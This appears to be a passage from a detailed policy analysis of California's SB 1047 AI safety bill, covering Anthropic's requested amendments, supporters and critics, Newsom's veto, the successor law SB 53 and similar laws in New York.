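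Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, replied to Musk's post. Headlines reported that he supported the bill, but his comments were more tentative. According to Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate*, he asked for evidence that the bill would restrict open weights, and offered a "charitable" reading of it as a way to require safety testing and prevent the release of dangerous models. bitbank's *イーロン・マスク氏とVitalik氏、米AI規制法案を支持*, a Japanese news brief, adds that he liked the category of "critical harm", which separated catastrophes from AI's other bad effects. His reading was close to the enrolled text, though he spoke of threats to the whole world and the bill's threshold for critical harm was much lower.

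Few supporters called themselves libertarians, but Aidan McLau, the founder of the start-up Topology AI, did. He also described himself as an accelerationist, meaning someone who wants AI to develop faster. He compared the bill to the seat-belt and licensing rules that let people keep driving cars, and thought any company with $100 million for training could afford some auditing. He promised to oppose anything more intrusive.

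The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the online debate as one between libertarians and more extreme libertarians, all of whom hated regulation. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was also sympathetic to the bill. Even Ball, who opposed it, later described the AI safety movement as broadly optimistic about technology and sceptical of massive state intervention in the economy.

### What Anthropic asked for

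Anthropic was the only leading AI company to negotiate over the bill in public and then speak well of the result. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. It wanted to keep a "safety core", under which developers would publish a safety plan, tell the truth about it and have a reason to make it work.

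Anthropic argued from its own experience that officials who had never built a frontier model would probably get detailed standards wrong. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, yet the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would decide what went in their safety plans. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a developer's plan that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability even if someone else had carried out the attack. Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks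 they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

Legislators adopted some of these requests in August and refused others.

| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the thresholds | Abolished the Division, but the agency could also lower the compute thresholds and write binding audit rules |
| Narrow enforcement before harm to the three cases above | Allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders for any violation |
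| Count the quality of a safety plan when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Drop uniform prices for computing | Adopted |
| Drop the references to perjury | Adopted |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Set a $10 million floor and kept the compute threshold |
| Drop customer checks by computing clusters | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the plan, and exclude contractors | Mostly refused, though contractors could rely on the developer's complaints channel |
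| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all clause on critical harm | Refused |

At least one refusal, to drop the customer checks, was defensible. Anthropic said the checks duplicated federal requirements, but the Commerce Department had only proposed such a rule, in January 2024, and it concerned foreign customers.

### "Benefits likely outweigh its costs"

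On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between its own proposal and the original. thezvi disagreed in *AI #78*, under the heading "You got most of what you wanted". He wrote that legislators had granted three of Anthropic's six major requests, mostly granted two and refused one, and estimated that it got at least three-quarters of what it asked for, weighted by importance. Anthropic had cared most about enforcement before harm occurred, where it got a compromise, so the two could have weighed the same changes differently.

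Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this". He expected that AI could be seriously misused within perhaps one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden" for companies like Anthropic.

Like the free-market critics, Amodei still worried about the binding rules for auditors and about court orders issued before anyone had been harmed. He also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's proponents, who he thought had given too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

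Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had been heavily involved in easing the bill's legal burdens. Some people listed the company as a supporter, but it never formally endorsed the final text. Its opinion of the compliance burden deserves some weight because it would have had to comply. That opinion is a less reliable guide to other companies' costs, since Anthropic already had a policy much like the one the bill required.

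Some opponents objected to the negotiation. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments appeared to be "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. His criticism was fair to the extent that Anthropic's list of requested changes had centred on enforcement.

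### Employees and founders

On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quoted their view that it was "feasible and appropriate" for these companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harms. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal.

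Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 names on a statement supporting the bill and cited a report that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed it: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Those 37 had something to lose by contradicting their employers, which makes it easier to believe they were sincere. But OpenAI alone had well over a thousand employees, so the statement does not show what most of them thought.

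Two of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had left OpenAI and accused it of making departing staff give up the right to criticise it or lose millions of dollars in equity. Kokotajlo told Hetzner that he had given up his equity rather than sign. A libertarian might normally defend such contracts because both sides agree to them, but the contracts also keep information from customers, investors and the public, who have no say in them. The bill's whistleblower protections would have overridden such contracts when employees took safety concerns to the state.

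Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, wrote *In Support of SB 1047*, giving the bill his "strong support" although the company opposed it. He explained that OpenAI had never offered him equity or asked him to sign a promise not to criticise it, which left him freer to speak.

Founders disagreed about the bill. On 16 August, Simon Last, a co-founder of the productivity software company Notion (2024), wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders in support. Notion built its products on other companies' models and expected no new duties under the bill. Last said he was not worried about indirect effects from rules on its suppliers, which Y Combinator's founders and Engine had warned about. His letter quoted the "reasonable assurance" standard, which Wiener had just replaced, so he was defending a stricter bill than the one that passed.

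Imbue, another start-up, had more at stake. The sponsors' page *Support for SB 1047* quotes its statement that it might one day develop covered models and thought the bill struck "an appropriate balance". Many more founders signed letters against the bill, but the signatures may overstate founders' opposition. McLau said that AI founders faced a general stigma for supporting regulation, and Y Combinator's Garry Tan warned Anthropic that its customers would notice its position. The investors' campaign was also better organised, and nobody surveyed founders who stayed silent.

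### Liability instead of licences

Supporters who disliked regulation often compared the bill with a licensing system like the one Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023. Under licensing, officials decide whether a product may exist and newcomers have to wait for their decision, whereas a liability rule lets a company decide for itself and makes it pay if its carelessness hurts people. Anthropic thought its version of liability would need no new agency and would let companies change their methods as they learned.

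Anthropic also responded to the comparisons between AI models and ordinary tools. It agreed that nobody should blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But it argued that AI developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them, because they can in principle train a system to refuse to help. This answers Ng's comparison to motors and Howard's to word processors fairly well when a company runs the model on its own servers, but it is weaker when the weights are published, because users can easily remove the refusals.

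Ball replied that the enrolled bill was more than a liability rule. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that the Frontier Model Division "still exists in all but name" and that the state's safety guidelines were "likely to become de facto rules". He also called the compliance standards murky. When standards are unclear, liability can be worse than licensing, because without the advance permission a licence gives, a company may learn only in court that its precautions were inadequate.

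The enrolled bill was somewhere between a licensing system and one based on liability for harm. It required no licence, but it imposed duties and audits on developers before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked the legislature for a bill that relied more purely on deterrence.

### Risks to people who never agreed to them

Amodei wrote that catastrophic risks were the AI problem "least likely to be addressed well by the market on its own". Economists call the underlying problem an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. If p is the chance of a disaster, L the damage and A everything the company owns, then

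expected harm to others = p × L

most the company can expect to lose = p × A, when L is greater than A.

Suppose a company worth $20 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $20 million, so a purely selfish owner would not pay $30 million for a precaution that eliminated the risk. The victims cannot bargain for a better deal, because most of them have never dealt with the company.

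In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that people may forbid some activities that merely risk harming others. His example was a person with epilepsy whom the community forbids to drive, and he thought the community should compensate that person for the disadvantage. SB 1047 offered developers no compensation, but it left them free to train and sell any model that did not pose an unreasonable risk.

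Notion raised a second kind of spillover, between companies. Last argued that a single catastrophe could destroy consumers' trust in AI generally and provoke "knee-jerk overregulation", hurting companies that had done nothing wrong. The nuclear industry shows how this could happen. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators did not approve the construction of another reactor for more than 30 years, although orders for new reactors had already been falling.

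Free-market critics could reply that nobody knew p. If it were 1 in 10 million, the expected harm in the example above would be $100,000, less than an audit might cost. They could also point out that innovation benefits outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions created, so a law that slowed AI would impose large losses on people who had no say in it. This is a strong argument against a law that stops useful models, but it matters much less if Anthropic was right that the burden was manageable, which is why the two sides kept returning to cost.

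### Promises the companies had already made

Wiener said the bill asked large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing", according to a copy of his statement on Longterm Wiki. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic described its own framework and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic as broadly similar in spirit to the bill's protocols. In the spring, Alexander had suggested in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that developers would probably satisfy the law by continuing the kind of testing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already did.

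On this view, the law would mostly have held companies to their promises, which almost all libertarians consider one of the state's few proper jobs. Amodei noted that some companies had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented them from making misleading statements about their plans or test results.

But the companies had made these promises to the general public, without a contract, and had kept the right to revise them. Critics could fairly say that turning a voluntary policy into a legal duty makes experimenting legally riskier. Anthropic itself described safety plans as "wet clay" and warned that rules made too early could lock the industry into poor practices. The enrolled text did let developers amend their own protocols. Yet no company had promised California annual independent audits or incident reports within 72 hours, so Wiener's description fit the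 bill's testing requirements much better than its other provisions.

### Information for buyers and courts

Last wrote as a buyer of AI models. He argued that it would be "an unrealistic and crippling burden" to make application developers alone ensure the safety of systems they had not built. A start-up cannot easily test a supplier's model for help with weapons, and may not know which supplier has been careful. Published protocols and audit reports would have helped start-ups compare suppliers, and a court could have used them to judge a supplier's conduct after a disaster.

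This argument has a precedent in the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which showed that when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on safety may gain nothing if its customers cannot see the difference. Amodei hoped that more transparency would instead produce a "race to the top".

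Free-market critics usually reply that honest sellers can disclose what they like, and that large customers can insist on seeing test results before they sign a contract. Developers might also have filled the compulsory documents with vague statements and redacted the useful details. The larger weakness in the argument for mandatory disclosure is that the victims of a catastrophe are usually not the developer's customers. A company choosing a chatbot for its help desk has little reason to pay extra for a model that is worse at designing pathogens. Disclosure would therefore have been more useful to courts, journalists and rival developers than to ordinary buyers.

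### Was it "light touch"?

Wiener called SB 1047 "a straightforward, common-sense, light-touch bill" that built on Biden's executive order on AI, according to Hetzner. The sponsors used the same phrase in their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. But the order mostly required developers to report large training runs and safety-test results to the federal government. SB 1047 would have added annual audits, signed compliance statements, customer checks by operators of computing clusters and a Board of Frontier Models.

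Ball had made this objection from the beginning. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, published in February, he pointed to the many time-consuming duties in the first version of the bill. The August coalition, whose letter NetChoice published, added that some of the bill's requirements exceeded even those of the EU's AI Act. This was true of the audits. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, but not to hire an outside auditor every year. The Act is much more demanding in other ways, and it also regulates uses of AI that SB 1047 left alone, such as screening job applicants.

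Mowshowitz thought this difference was the best reason for people who liked markets to accept the bill. In an essay after the veto, he summarised its main duty as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". He warned that a state which did not regulate a few large models would instead regulate uses, with a growing list of rules for every business that deployed AI. Ball shared that fear, and noted that California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, but he still opposed SB 1047. The bill would not have stopped legislators from regulating uses too, so it would have spared businesses that burden only if legislators had treated it as a substitute.

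The bill was "light touch" in that it affected few companies and let them write their own safety plans, but it imposed many duties on them. Amodei thought the remaining burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the executive branch took "a judicious approach to implementation". That condition mattered most for the audits, whose rules the state agency had yet to write.

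## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what followed?

Amodei's cautious approval of SB 1047 depended on how sensibly California's officials would apply it, but they never applied it because Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a model's size was a poor measure of its risk, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, that the bill ignored where people used AI, and that rules should rest on evidence. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law from the same senator, although three of his four objections applied to it too.

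### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor asked whether the law should select models by their cost and computing power or by their "actual risks regardless of these factors". He feared that the thresholds would cover too few companies, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Free-market critics had also called compute a crude measure, but Andreessen Horowitz feared instead that the thresholds would cover too many companies.

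Newsom was right that a small model could be dangerous, and DeepSeek's cheap R1 strengthened his case within four months. But a legislature can widen a law that covers too little. His complaint would also apply to any law that deals with part of a problem, including the deepfake bills he had signed that month.

Howard, Ng and the AI Alliance had wanted legislators to regulate products instead of models, and Newsom came close to agreeing. He wrote that the bill ignored whether a system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". If a hotel had used a covered model to answer questions about bookings, the enrolled text would have placed no duties on the hotel. The model's developer would have had to test it for catastrophic abilities whether or not any hotel used it, because a criminal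 could have used the same model to plan an attack on a water system.

Newsom's complaint applies better to a large model that did only simple jobs and passed every test, because the company would still have had to pay for annual audits.

Newsom's last reason was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where AI's abilities were heading. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was writing, and to his own agencies' work on threats to critical infrastructure. But the companies held most of the relevant evidence, and without SB 1047's testing and reporting rules, the state depended on what they chose to publish.

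Newsom rejected much of the free-market case. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve," he wrote, "I disagree." He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he wanted mandatory safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", which are incompatible with permissionless innovation for frontier models. He also rejected OpenAI's argument, made a month earlier, that national security risks were only for Washington to handle, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

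In his veto message, Newsom did not mention open-source models, developers' liability or the constitutional objections, although critics had focused much of their effort on these issues. He praised California's lead in AI but did not predict that any company would leave. Twelve days before the veto, however, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he had expressed concern about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers.

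### Who believed him?

Wiener thought Newsom's reasons contradicted one another. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarised them as a complaint that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed the governor's suggestions while the bill could still be amended, and noted that the companies' voluntary promises were still unenforceable. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. That was a weak reply, since an expert's support for a bill doesn't replace measurements of what models can do.

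Mowshowitz went through Newsom's veto message line by line and concluded that Newsom had hidden his real motives. He suggested three possibilities: worry about harming the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition. He argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill covering more models. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill because it was not comprehensive enough. Mowshowitz thought Ball did, but Ball corrected him, saying he believed only that Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI later.

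The bill's opponents did not seem to take Newsom's stated reason literally either. Nancy Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate AI instead of big technology companies, even though he had just objected that the bill did not cover small models. Marc Andreessen thanked him on X for choosing economic growth over what he called "safetyism".

Nobody outside the governor's office can prove why he vetoed the bill. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry lobbied hard against it. A coalition supporting it, which by then included more than a hundred Hollywood figures, also lobbied hard. Polls suggest that the veto was not a response to public opinion. Brice cited a YouGov survey in which nearly 80 per cent of voters nationally supported the bill. Critics had long complained that poll questions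 were slanted, so the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, wrote a new question with Ball and randomised the order of the arguments. It found 62 per cent in support and 25 per cent opposed, compared with 59 and 20 per cent under the institute's earlier wording, so the margin hardly changed. But most respondents had probably thought little about the bill, and Newsom could reasonably have expected few of them to remember the veto.

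At a conference that December, Martin Casado of a16z admitted that, as a venture capitalist, he was biased. "So I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," he said, according to Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. He added that he had been driving it on SB 1047, and that he hoped academics and technologists would advise lawmakers in future.

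Casado still opposed the bill itself. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who appeared with him, had counted about 120 federal AI proposals and 600 state ones in the past year, and Casado called SB 1047 the worst of them because it made developers liable. He said that "maybe" liability was worth trying for AI, but that it would break with 30 to 40 years of software policy.

In October, two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment's California programme had questioned whether the break was so large. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), they argued that tort law already required developers to take reasonable care, so the veto left companies to guess how a court would later judge their precautions. They wanted future debates to focus on the standards that would satisfy this duty. They may have been too confident about how courts would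 apply the duty to AI, given the uncertainty described by Ramakrishnan and his co-authors at RAND. But their point weakens the view that the veto protected developers from liability, because victims could still sue.

### The experts' report

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help design better rules (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent supporter of SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had signed the appeal for a veto.

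In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) did not argue for or against any particular bill, but they rejected the idea that legislators must wait for harm before acting. They counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier industries as evidence, along with recorded injuries. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

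This answers the August coalition's objection that the harms were "entirely theoretical", but the nuclear comparison makes the case for AI regulation look stronger than it is. Physicists understood nuclear explosions well enough to calculate their effects, while the working group itself described AI model testing as immature and reported that experts disagreed about whether societal-scale harm was months or decades away.

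The group's historical examples support compulsory disclosure more directly. Tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking, which limited consumers' choices and led to years of expensive litigation. Energy companies had internal documents on climate risk that the public did not see. The working group did not accuse AI companies of similar conduct, but concluded that governments should draw on an industry's expertise and have independent people check its claims. Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify". Kohler and Klaus had used the same phrase for SB 1047, and Klaus was one of the report's many contributors.

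The working group also reviewed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, and Google thought a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro might within months give significant help with high-impact cyberattacks. These results came mostly from companies' publications, and the working group warned that exam scores can be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. A high virology score, for example, does not show that an amateur could use the model to grow a virus. Still, Newsom had asked for evidence about where AI's abilities were heading, and his experts thought the evidence of risk had grown.

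Free-market critics could also find support in the report. It advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. SB 1047's exclusion for information available elsewhere had the same purpose. The group called threshold measures such as compute "often imperfect but necessary" and wanted officials to be able to replace them as well as update the numbers.

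Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that the recommendations "mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed". That is fair for the parts of the bill that would have produced information, namely whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside testing, and Li's involvement makes the agreement on them more striking. But the experts mostly avoided the parts that had frightened investors. Their report's eight principles included nothing like SB 1047's penalties or its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and Transformer itself noted the lack of serious discussion of liability.

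### What SB 53 kept

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the least disputed parts of SB 1047. In July, soon after the final report appeared, he added rules requiring large developers to publish their safety practices (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which differs from the vetoed bill as follows.

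| | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations |
| Exemption for smaller companies | None | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from listed causes, or comparable harms | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, from listed causes |
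| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer must publish a plan and follow it |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Shutdown capability, yearly audits, checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
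| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| CalCompute | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded |

SB 53 met the start-ups' main objection by tying most of its requirements to company revenue. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections. The clause on civil penalties covers only larger companies. This leaves a gap that SB 1047 did not have, because a company with little revenue could spend far more than $100 million training a model and still avoid most of the law. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product.

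SB 53 also gave open-weight developers nearly everything they had asked for. It has no shutdown requirement and no ban on risky releases, so a company can release a large model if it also publishes the required information. The law also settled a dispute about fine-tuning. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that SB 1047 would impose duties on anyone who modified a covered model. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations, so a start-up does not become one by adapting Meta's model.

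SB 53 dropped liability for a catastrophe. The state can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or report something, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own plan, but causing harm is not itself a violation. The law also has no cost threshold, so nobody has to find an average price for computing, and it counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards the 10^26 total. These changes removed the two questions about cost that had troubled Midha and the August coalition.

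SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic requested in 2024. It lets companies write their own safety plans and grants most of the requests that legislators refused that year, including a 15-day reporting deadline and the removal of checks on cloud customers. It leaves out Anthropic's proposal that a company with a poor safety plan should share liability for a disaster.

Three of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also applied to SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold, leaves out small models and ignores where people use a model. The legislature acknowledged the second problem in the law's findings, noting that models from smaller companies may one day need further legislation. Newsom had written as if the threshold were a basic flaw, yet he signed a bill that kept it once the duties were light enough. A crude threshold does matter less when crossing it leads mainly to paperwork, but his decision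 supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that the burden on companies mattered more to Newsom than the reasons he gave.

The official account of SB 53 emphasised evidence. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented the law as a response to the experts' recommendations, and quoted all three leaders of the group saying that it moved California towards their principles. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), he wrote that the law would help the state monitor and respond to serious incidents. Lack of evidence was the only objection in his veto message that a later bill could meet without covering more models or more uses.

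### What the lighter law gave up

Much of the weakening happened late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed amendments that dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules, moved companies' assessments of their internal models from public documents to confidential summaries for the state, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, less than half an hour of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

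The amendments also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, mostly to events that hurt someone. SB 1047 would have counted a theft of model weights that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, but SB 53 counts a theft only if it results in death or injury. That fits the free-market view that the state should respond to real damage. However, a stolen model may be hardest to contain after the damage has begun, and early warnings are the evidence that legislators lacked in 2024.

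Supporters of stricter rules objected most to the lack of a minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a company could lawfully publish a plan that amounted to doing "essentially nothing", and could abandon a promise by publishing an updated plan. The law's text supports this reading. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including the security of its model weights and its use of outside testers, but does not say how good the approach must be. The developer can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics will notice the change, and a court might consider it in a negligence case, but the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty for it.

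The advocacy group also thought that, without audits, officials would enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases". Whistleblowers therefore matter to SB 53, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has broken its plan.

### How the critics responded

The day after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, including audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. SB 53 later covered the last two. In October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had supported SB 1047, proposed in Time that AI companies publish more about their models' abilities, goals and risks. In 2025 Ball worked briefly on AI policy in the Trump White House. That September he praised SB 53's drafters for respecting technical reality and showing some restraint.

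Ball's approval of SB 53 was consistent with his criticism of SB 1047. He had objected to the earlier bill's length, its uncertain liability and the officials who would run it, and SB 53 left out most of what he disliked. He had also taken AI's dangers more seriously than most of SB 1047's opponents, calling it "legitimate to have serious concerns about the trajectory of AI". In October 2025 he published a draft federal law that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans while blocking several kinds of state AI regulation. He and Wiener now agreed on the main duty and disagreed mostly about whether the state or federal government should impose it.

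Andreessen Horowitz changed its position less. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, welcomed its provisions for start-ups but complained that it still regulated how companies developed AI. He warned that this would squeeze out start-ups and entrench the largest companies. The firm had made the same prediction about SB 1047, but the argument is weaker against SB 53 because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The fixed costs of complying with those duties therefore fall mostly on established companies rather than their challengers.

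Larger companies did not campaign as loudly as they had in 2024, though Transformer reported that they were quietly pushing back against a much weaker bill. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, wrote that AI companies saw the bill as the first step down a "slippery slope". After the signing, OpenAI called the law a step towards harmonising state and federal rules "if implemented correctly", and Jack Clark of Anthropic praised it for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). To address the companies' fear of conflicting rules, the drafters included a provision under which California's emergency office can let a developer follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's. The law also overrides new local ordinances on the subject.

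Whistleblower protection became more controversial once the harsher provisions were gone. The newsletter Out of Control's *More on SB 53* called the protection a "layoff shield", objecting that an employee could quickly get a court order by showing "reasonable cause" and that the rules relied on vague terms such as "loss of control". The standard is low, and an appeal does not suspend the order. But the employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the company punished a protected disclosure, and under the law a temporary order does not prevent a company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct. A safety researcher who had reported nothing would not be protected from an ordinary layoff.

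SB 53 left one of the investors' legal objections unresolved. Like SB 1047, it does not specify whether it covers developers with no business in California. In September 2025, a16z's lawyers argued that many state AI bills, including SB 53, risked violating constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce.

### Did the veto invite broader regulation?

Ball supported the veto but feared that Newsom's reasoning, which tied the danger of AI to how people used it, might lead the state to write rules for every use. He expected those rules to begin with "high-stakes" decisions and then spread, since American officials define such terms broadly. He noted that "critical infrastructure" already included casinos and ballparks. He also worried that disappointed supporters of SB 1047 would join forces with unions and other groups that disliked AI for different reasons. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a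 podcast associated with effective altruism, had already asked whether they should join a "popular front" for one huge bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation predicted that the bill's opponents would regret rejecting a narrow law.

California was already regulating uses of AI. Newsom had signed 17 AI bills in the month before the veto, by his office's count, although its list contains 18. The bills covered matters such as sexual deepfakes, health insurers' use of AI and political advertising. One of them, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It has no threshold for size or cost, and Mowshowitz pointed out that it also applies to people who publish open models or substantially modify them. AB 2013 therefore imposes paperwork on small developers whom SB 1047 would not have covered, though it attracted much less attention.

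The legislature passed these laws before the veto, so the 2025 session is a better test of the veto's effects. The California Governor's Office (2025) listed new laws on companion chatbots and on police use of AI, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counted more than a dozen AI laws in all. Unlike SB 1047, the chatbot law, SB 243, lets injured users sue for damages and applies to companies of any size. It therefore poses a greater legal risk to a two-person start-up selling an AI companion than SB 1047 would have.

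However, legislators passed SB 243 after parents blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides, so the law responded to the kind of reported harm that free-market critics had asked legislators to wait for. Newsom also rejected some of the broadest proposals. In October 2025 he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of AI to discipline and fire workers. The state's privacy regulator did adopt wide-ranging rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, but it had published a draft before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

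Ball was therefore right about the direction of regulation, but the veto was probably not the main cause. The alliance he feared did not take over frontier AI policy. Some of the groups behind SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53 and accepted a narrower law. Hammond's prediction was wrong about frontier models but more accurate about companies that sell AI products.

Regulating misuse also proved harder than many critics had assumed. Two of the 2024 laws restricted deceptive election deepfakes, a harmful use of AI, without regulating the models themselves. A federal judge blocked most of one within weeks and ruled against both in August 2025, finding that one violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 overrode the other. Rules about what people may say with AI can face stronger constitutional objections than rules about testing the models.

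### New York, Illinois and Washington

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which, like SB 1047, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it in November for requiring "reasonable safety protocols", the standard that SB 53 lacked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and replaced most of the text with language close to SB 53.

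New York's amended law still differs from SB 53 in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same limit as SB 1047, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies, which is closer to the Frontier Model Division than anything in SB 53. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law addresses the objections to liability and vague standards in much the same way as SB 53, but a libertarian who disliked the Division has reason to dislike the new office.

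Investors opposed both New York's bill and its sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future, the political group that a16z had helped launch, chose him as its first target. Supporters of SB 1047 had lost to a lobbying campaign, but Bores faced a campaign against his own election, which might discourage other legislators from writing similar bills, whatever the merits of his.

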